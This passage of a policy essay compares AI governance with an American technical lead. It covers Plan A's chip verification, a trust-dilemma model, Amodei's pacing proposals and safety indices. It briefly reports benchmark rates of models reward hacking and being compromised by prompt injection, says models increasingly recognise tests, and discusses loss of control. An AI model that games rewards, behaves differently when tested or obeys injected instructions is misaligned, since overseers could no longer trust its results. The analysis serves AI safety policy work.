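The most detailed policy proposal based on this view appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this policy "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

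Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan's text but is not a listed co-author, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Each government assumes that the other will try to cheat. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments order those firms to sell only to licensed customers, and they send inspectors to check. They find existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres, which are hard to hide. Plan A estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them. The chips then go into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can monitor the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

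With that in place, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them for alignment research. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Kokotajlo described the plan's principles on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Research would slow down, developers would publish how they train their models, and other companies and countries would catch up with the leaders. Progress would also have to be reversible, so if the deal collapsed, both countries would destroy the data centres they had built since signing it. Otherwise the new race would start with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much compute as the old one.

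According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If it does happen, Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he likens to Russian roulette. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and also avoid catastrophe. He prefers it to the alternatives because he thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn against people under current conditions.

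The plan deliberately gives up the American lead. Alexander explains that China would have a reason to sign because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Readers of a critique by the research group Forethought objected that the deal would empower China. The plan would accept that result because it treats the race itself as the greater threat.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. The coalition's inspectors would rely on the tracking of AI chips.

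### Coercion by a stronger country

A country with excellent rules and weak AI might still have to obey a country with strong AI. The best reply available to Katzke and Futerman is that nuclear weapons will still protect the weaker country unless superintelligence is militarily decisive, and if it is, trying to build it first is likely to end in war, loss of control or dictatorship.

That works at the extremes but doesn't cover the cases in between. A rival whose AI could break into banks and power grids might put great pressure on a country without defeating its nuclear deterrent. To resist, the country would need capable AI of its own, and good rules would not replace it. Those who put governance first can accept this, as Katzke and Futerman do when they allow for a broad technological advantage. But it narrows their claim, because a lead would still matter in every contest short of superintelligence.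 Plan A tries to address these cases by holding both countries to the same ceiling, which helps only if China agrees and complies.

### Whether governance can bind a rival

American law does not apply in Beijing. Pessimists see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a trust dilemma instead, where each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table prints this last pair the other way round, if the row player's payoff comes first. That would make restraint the better choice even against a racing rival, which contradicts the text.)

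Let *R* be the payoff to each country when both hold back, *T* the payoff from racing alone, *P* the payoff when both race, and *S* the payoff from holding back alone. In a trust dilemma, a country should hold back if the probability *p* that its rival will do the same satisfies

*p* > (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

With the paper's numbers, the threshold is 1/9, or about 11%. A government could think its rival was probably cheating and still do better by holding back, which is why Katzke and Futerman say verification doesn't have to be perfect.

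But the result depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a government would need to be 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If holding back alone were worth −50 instead of 0, it would need to be about 86% confident. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence would be enough. Someone who believes that the winner gains lasting dominance will set *T* high and *S* very low. Restraint then makes sense only if the dangers of racing bring *T* back down, and a government that is sure it can control its AI won't believe that they do.

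Katzke and Futerman's own example shows that a state may build a superintelligence even if it thinks its rival probably won't. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to lower its estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10%.

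On the forum where the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one critic argued that even shared fear would not make a treaty stable, because each country could always gain power by going somewhat beyond the agreed ceiling. The critic expected frightened governments to set a lower ceiling and then cheat on that. Another participant replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. This is true, but it is a weak basis for an agreement that is supposed to work without trust.

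Some governance works without an agreement. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods for controlling AI, even with adversaries. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Like Sheehan, he expects an American slowdown to slow China too. Both steps could reduce the danger from careless governments, though neither would stop a government that was determined to race.

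### Whether verification would work

Large AI projects are physically hard to hide. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The brief recommends protecting whistleblowers and does not accept developers' own reports as a substitute for outside inspection. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests satellite images could provide a further check.

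The cost looks manageable too. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and might add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander reports that Plan A calculates that if China hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips, a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

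Katzke and Futerman discuss work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors tend to see either too little to reassure their own side or so much that they threaten the security of the country they inspect. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project should be easier to inspect than most weapons programmes, because it would look different from civilian AI work and nobody would yet depend on its product. A government could also keep the chips that run its military AI away from those that train new models. But Plan A covers nearly all AI chips, including those that ordinary businesses use, so its inspectors would see far more than the narrow treaty in *The Manhattan Trap* requires.

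In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the system would be as "trustless" as its designers claim. Each side would have to trust the original count of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist. Even a perfect monitor could only detect violations, and could not give a government a reason to stay in the deal once its leaders or the balance of power had changed.

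Plan A's supporters accept part of Friedman's objection. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A is therefore meant to finish its work within a decade or two. The objection counts most against a permanent agreement, though Plan A would still have to survive several American elections.

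Algorithms are harder to inspect than chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that this would make control harder. For now the danger seems distant. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread across separate locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. According to the plan, training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers.

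Plan A tries to postpone the problem by letting AI improve through more chips instead of better algorithms. One participant in the forum discussion thought regulators would fail at this. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that quietly makes its model smarter. By the time a small American agency works out what happened, European and American companies have copied the method. He doubted such agencies could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and a breakthrough would have greater effects if the world had kept building data centres.

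His alternative was to destroy the chip factories and their equipment, which he thought would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would then give its owner a much bigger advantage. Under either approach, verification could plausibly gain several years, but nobody has shown that it could work indefinitely.

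### Abuse by the state

A government strong enough to stop dangerous AI might use that strength against its own people. Katzke and Futerman fear that a race could concentrate power, but regulation could do so too if officials decided which companies were allowed to train models and for what purposes.

Plan A would spread power out. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single world regulator. Developers would have to publish the values they put into their models, and many companies in several countries would reach the same level of capability. Because training a frontier model still requires huge data centres, inspectors would not need to monitor people's home computers.

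These safeguards depend on governments leaving AI in private hands. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that they would. A government that believed superintelligence was near could take over the companies, and the commenter pointed out that American law already provides ways to do this. In China, the ruling party would supervise developers from the start, and transparency about training methods would not make the party answerable to anyone.

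The danger also grows with time. Alexander admits that once academic hardware can train a dangerous model, stopping progress entirely might require measures that look authoritarian. In his account, the plan ends around 2040 with AI systems in charge of the nuclear arsenals, so that no human leader can launch the weapons in a coup. Elected governments would still make ordinary policy, but everyone's protection from tyranny would depend on those systems being aligned, and Kokotajlo himself doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time.

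## The view that a lead is valuable because it buys time for safety

Amodei thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, but he also thinks American companies could lose control of what they build. He reconciles these concerns by treating a technical lead as time that can be used for safety work. A country that is ten months ahead can spend a few months making its systems safer and still be in front afterwards, while a country level with its rival cannot. How much safer the systems become depends on how developers and governments use that time, which is a question of governance.

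A lead can provide time as a head start or as room for delay. A head start is the period before rivals match a new model, when defenders can use it to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and combine software flaws on its own. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on AI competition with China, reports that the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in an August 2026 report on automated AI research that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a similar model widely by the end of the year. On that estimate, the United States had about four months left to strengthen its defences. The leader gives up nothing to get a head start, but the time runs out whether or not anyone has used it.

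If researchers need more time to make a developer's next model safe, the developer has to postpone it. The delay lets rivals narrow the gap, but it can reduce the risk of loss of control, which a head start over China does little to reduce.

### How Anthropic came to argue for delay

In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic wrote that democracies had to lead in AI and that time was short. It said AI might be comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would be by 2030. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the developer of such a system could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow equipment and software might hold them back. At those speeds, each copy could do 5 to 50 years of human work during a six-month lead, which helps explain why Anthropic cares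 so much about a lead of months.

The *2028* paper of May 2026 sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead, which Anthropic thinks the United States might secure if it closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. China would then match a 2028 American breakthrough only in 2029 or 2030, giving democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. In the paper's bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic worries that companies in such a close race would release models without prudent testing, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

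But in the good scenario, American laboratories are still releasing much more capable models in 2028, and their lead is still growing. Nobody uses the lead to delay development, so the breathing room is a head start. Amodei made the case for slowing down four months later.

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He wrote in September 2026 that studying alignment on the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks models are capable enough that researchers can learn a great deal from them about how training goes wrong. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's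 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also use the time for better-run operations, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

His plan has three steps. First, each company admits embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies. He adds the condition that slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

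Amodei therefore hopes to gain time without giving up much of the lead. If all American companies slow down together, none falls behind the others, and if chip controls slow China as well, the gap between the two countries does not have to shrink. This plan is more ambitious than using up an existing lead, and it depends on competitors and governments cooperating.

### The speed limit and conditional pacing

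The second essay, published on 30 November 2026, turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test and audit the models. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security did not match its capability.

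The remaining principle is a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. A developer that finishes a frontier model much more capable than the last would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study each new model before it helps create another. IFP worries that jumps as large as the one to Mythos could come every week or even every day. Under Amodei's limit, one generation could help build the next at most four to six times a year, even if training took no time.

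Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after training ends, which is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to impose. During that time, its staff may still use the model for safety and security research once they have checked that it is safe to use inside the company.

IFP would make pacing conditional. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff out of that work. The company could use them to deploy existing AI more widely or to research ways of making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. This kind of pacing would divert a company's resources as much as it would delay its progress, and the company would give up little if the dangerous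 kind of automation never arrived.

The same report recommends extending the American lead through tighter chip controls and better protection of model weights. IFP argues that a larger lead would make it easier for companies and the government to justify managing risks, and that companies could then move computing power from automated AI research to alignment and security. This prediction about their behaviour is plausible, but IFP does not test it.

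### What a month is worth

An illustration with invented numbers shows how time and governance work together. Suppose a developer's next generation of models carries a 20% risk of disaster, and that safety work before their release lowers the risk to

*R* = 20% × e^(−*km*),

where *m* is the number of months the developer spends and *k* measures how well it uses them. If *k* is 0.1, six months bring the risk down to 11.0%. If *k* is 0.01, twelve months still leave it at 17.7%. With no months to spend, it stays at 20% whatever *k* is.

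The formula multiplies *k* by *m*, so doubling either has the same effect, and neither helps if the other is zero. A developer with a *k* of 0.01 would need five years to cut the risk as much as a developer with a *k* of 0.1 does in six months. Good governance also makes the lead more valuable. One more month would cut the risk by about another percentage point after the six months at 0.1, but by less than 0.2 points after the twelve months at 0.01.

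In reality *k* changes over time. Amodei's remark about bacteria implies that it was close to zero in 2023. If he is right, extra months help most when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn something useful from them but not yet dangerous, and a country that used up its lead earlier would have wasted it. AI systems that do safety research might also raise *k*, if people can trust their work.

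The largest omission is the chance that a rival overtakes the developer while it waits. Suppose each month of delay adds one percentage point to the chance that this happens and leads to harm as grave as the original disaster. Simply adding the two risks gives these results:

| Months spent | *k* | Risk from own models | Added risk from rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20.0% | 0% | 20.0% |
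| 6 | 0.1 | 11.0% | 6% | 17.0% |
| 12 | 0.1 | 6.0% | 12% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 18.8% | 6% | 24.8% |
| 12 | 0.01 | 17.7% | 12% | 29.7% |

With good safety work, delay is worthwhile for about seven months and then starts to do more harm than good, but with poor safety work it is never worthwhile. Even the first month is worthwhile only if *k* is above roughly 0.05, so a government that expects its developers to waste the time has a sound reason to tell them to hurry. Advocates of a slowdown therefore have to show that developers would use the time well, as Amodei recognises. The harm from a month's delay is just as uncertain. It would be smaller if China slowed when the United States did, and larger if a small loss of ground could be decisive.

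The formula also leaves out accidents in the rival's own systems, which American caution does not prevent, and the chance that someone steals the model weights, which would eliminate the lead.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disputes Amodei's claim that the right choices could make the risks very small, apparently without much help from international agreements. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, even if AI speeds up the safety research. In the illustration, cutting the risk from 20% to 1% would take 25 years at a *k* of 0.01 and 30 months at 0.1, and even 30 months is longer than the largest lead Anthropic hopes for.

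Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while working to slow China down. This fallback is close to Amodei's main plan, but the two disagree about whether the lead alone could ever buy enough time.

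### Whether a leader would spend its lead

All of this assumes that a leader will give up some of its advantage when safety requires it. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 provides some evidence both for and against this assumption.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. In one sense this follows from the view that a lead buys time, since a company without a lead has no extra time to use for safety. But it also means that Anthropic would continue development when a race is close, which is when it expects safety to suffer most.

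A company could also nearly always say that its lead was too small. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The United States might therefore lead China by a year while no American company leads the next by more than a few months. If one company stops, its American competitors pass it, but the country loses little of its lead.

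Rules for the whole industry would remove that problem. Amodei wrote in September that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to pace development, because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes the passage. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted new tools for the same reason.

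Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November 2026 to January 2027 because it first wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

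This went further than the February policy seems to have required, since by Amodei's description no American company had much of a lead over the others. The company made other sacrifices. According to Mynavi News, it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It also began requiring its most sensitive work to be done on tightly restricted computing clusters.

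Still, delaying one stage of training is much less than a pause, and smaller-scale research continued inside the company. If all American frontier developers had stopped for six weeks and China had not, the delay would have used up about 12% of a 12-month lead or 23% of a 6-month lead. In the illustration, six weeks would lower a 20% risk to 17.4% if Anthropic used the time well and to 19.7% if it used the time badly.

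The delay has had no obvious financial cost. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. Many things move a share price, but investors clearly did not treat the delay as a disaster. The delay is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that the company would accept a serious loss for safety. A better test would come in January, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety. A second or third extension while a competitor released a stronger model would be much better evidence.

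Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a large enough lead to leave time for precautions, which makes failing to use that time harder to excuse.

### Who decides whether the time is well spent

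If the benefit depends on *k*, somebody has to judge *k*, and the developers have a stake in the answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. The American Conservative is harsher, arguing that costly rules would create a cartel by protecting established companies from new competitors.

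A motive of this kind makes outside checks more important, though it does not show that the time would be wasted. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and his embedded evaluators are meant to provide an outside check. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who cannot see how a model was trained may be unable to tell whether six extra weeks improved it.

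The American Conservative also questions how independent the evaluators are. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the magazine notes that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The article adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

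These links deserve attention, though METR's published work appears independent. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI itself. WPXI reported this finding and the delay in the same story. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's models now improve about as much on such tasks in six weeks as they did in twelve weeks a year ago. Unless safety researchers also worked faster, each month would be less useful for safety than it used to be.

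### Whether seeking a lead makes the race worse

Amodei admits a tension in his strategy. A leading company has more influence over how others behave, he writes, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". So it matters how the company gains time for safety work. Suppose it speeds up its research to finish a model six months early, then holds the model back for six months to make it safe. The public gets the model on the original date, and researchers have had six months to study it, but competitors have probably sped up too. If export controls instead slow a rival by six months, the company can take that time for safety without speeding up first. Anthropic's emphasis on chips and distillation therefore makes sense, even to someone who doubts its motives.

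However, slowing a rival may provoke it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression. But he asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. The first question raises the security dilemma that Arbel and Tokson describe. Even if the United States intends to use its lead for safety, Beijing has no way to confirm that intention when it sees the chip controls.

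The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September essay's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The editorial shows how easily a call for joint restraint can look like a way to keep China behind when it is paired with a demand for tighter controls, though it does not show that the government changed its plans.

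The *2028* paper came out before these criticisms, but it comes closest to answering them. Anthropic argues that a close race is the destabilising situation, because companies and governments then feel unable to be careful. It expects safety talks with China to go best while the United States has a large advantage. It also points out that Beijing started its major domestic chip programmes years before the export controls, which suggests that American restrictions did not cause China's ambitions. Anthropic warns that calling the competition a "race" can give the false impression of a finish line, after which one side has won for good.

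The point about chip programmes is a fair answer to anyone who thinks China would relax if the United States did, but it does not answer Bauschard's question about what China would do while the gap was widening. To extend its lead from several months to two years, the United States would have to pass through a period in which Chinese leaders could see that they were losing. Katzke and Futerman place the danger of a pre-emptive attack in such a period. Anthropic compares a close race with a secure lead and says little about the transition from one to the other. Its language does not help either, since Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line but in the same paper wants democracies to be "winning in 2028" and hopes for an "overwhelming AI advantage".

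Bessent's account of the Beijing summit gives some support to the claim about talks, because he thought the American lead had made China interested in guardrails. But he was defending his own government's policy, and being interested in talks is much less than reaching an agreement.

Some critics object that a slowdown among democracies would be too narrow even if it worked. An essay from the Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance must extend beyond one coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an authority that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. China would have to agree to be bound by such a body, and in his third step Amodei would ask for its cooperation while keeping the export controls that hold it back. Plan A at least offers China a tie, whereas Amodei's approach would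 require it to accept second place in return for a lower risk of disaster. He has not yet explained why China's leaders would agree to that.

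## How the quality of AI governance is assessed

The result in the illustration of how delay lowers risk depended on *k*, the measure of how well a developer uses its time. Nobody can observe *k* directly, so assessors look at what a developer or government publishes, how its staff work, how its models behave in tests, and what harm follows. Published policies are the easiest evidence to collect, but a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. Outcomes are stronger evidence, but the worst ones are rare, and an assessor who waits for them cannot warn anyone in time.

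### Grades for developers

The best-known rating of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, especially AI. The index's July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collect the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts assigns letter grades. Not every expert grades every domain, and each decides which indicators within a domain matter most. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the experts' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

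| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
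| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

This method gives each domain a sixth of the total. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information and D+ for existential safety average to a C+, the same as its overall grade, but openness would be little help if the company lost control of a model. Going by the letter grades, leaving out information sharing would lower Anthropic's score only from 2.66 to about 2.5, and the nine companies would stay in the same order.

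A bigger problem is the evidence behind the grades. Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results on how models behave, and one, new in this edition, covers serious incidents and how companies responded. Most of the others depend on what companies publish or report about themselves, which the institute admits it cannot verify and has to assume is true. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the institute's survey. Mistral, a French developer of open models, objected that the framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some indicators, since a company that gives its weights away cannot monitor everyone who uses them, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no full safety framework.

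The index is better at detecting withdrawn promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything to replace it. Anyone can find such changes by comparing two versions of a document, but it is much harder to tell when a company ignores a pledge it has kept on paper.

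Some of the panel's findings concern who holds power inside a company, which is closer to actual practice. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and outsiders cannot tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release if the executives wanted to go ahead. Safety frameworks often leave such questions open. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review, counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that even the more complete frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

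Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers only on what they disclose about their models, such as training data. The average score has dropped from 58 to 40 out of 100, according to an analysis by Fudan University. Developers may have more to hide, the index may have become stricter, or developers may be withholding methods that fast followers could use to catch up. A lower score can therefore accompany better protection of a technical lead.

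### Tests of the models themselves

Outsiders can test a model without relying on the developer's word. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which did best, 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A single grade for Google would hide the contrast between Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate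 of reward hacking and Gemini 4 Argon's strong resistance to prompt injection.

The number of attempts also makes a large difference. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A *P* of 2.3% after 15 attempts implies a *p* of about 0.16%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 14% chance of success with 100 attempts and a 79% chance with 1,000. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they might do better. A criminal with an automated tool can easily make 1,000 attempts, so even the best score in this test may not show that a model is safe from someone so persistent. Gray Swan itself found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

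Good results are also weaker evidence when a model can recognise a test, as Rendall and colleagues warned. Bengio and colleagues say that it has become more common for models to do so.

Testers have commercial ties too. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, but it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have secured it a good result there.

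### Security levels for model weights

A model can pass all these tests and still be easy to steal. The Future of Life Institute does not grade the protection of model weights because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual standard, with five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should keep out.

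| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading cyber power's standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
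| 5 | A leading cyber power's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A security level ties a company's defences to a particular threat, which a letter grade does not. In the formula *E* = *L* × *q*, *q* is the chance that nobody steals the weights. A company at level 3 might have a *q* close to 1 against criminals and perhaps 0.1 against a determined intelligence service. At 0.1, a 12-month lead over China would be worth 1.2 months. RAND listed 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, and a developer has to guard against all of them because one successful attack is enough to steal them.

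A company's claim to have reached a security level is unverified until outsiders try to break in. RAND's attacker budgets may also be out of date. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. With a model like that, an attacker on a level 2 budget may be able to do work that required a level 3 team in 2024, so a developer that leaves its defences unchanged could become easier to steal from.

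### National indices

Indices that rank countries mostly measure things other than security. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes a Government AI Readiness Index on how well placed governments are to use AI in public services. Its 2024 edition scored 188 countries on 40 indicators in three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The United States came first. The indicators include cybersecurity, but none covers whether a country could prevent the theft of model weights or contain a runaway agent. A strong technology sector also raises a country's score, so using the index to test whether governance matters more than a technical lead would count part of the lead as governance.

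The Global Index on Responsible AI largely avoids that problem. Its first edition, also from 2024, covered 138 countries and 19 themes, including children's rights, labour protection and access to legal remedies. For each theme, researchers looked at the government's rules, its actions and the work of outside groups. The Netherlands came first. One theme covers safety, accuracy and reliability, but none is specifically about theft of models, military use or loss of control. A country could do well on either index and still have poor national AI security.

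National rules can also differ sharply from what companies do. The European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation, yet the top European developer, Mistral, came last in the *AI Safety Index*. More countries have set up government-backed safety institutes, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the infrastructure for responsible AI is not keeping up with deployment.

Counting laws would miss much of what the American government does about AI. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it used an export-control directive, which needed no AI safety statute. A rule's details can also matter as much as its existence. Under Trump's executive order, the government asks for a month's access to models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive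 order* (2026). An index might count either version as one rule, though testers could do far more in 90 days than in a month.

### What an assessor would need from armed forces

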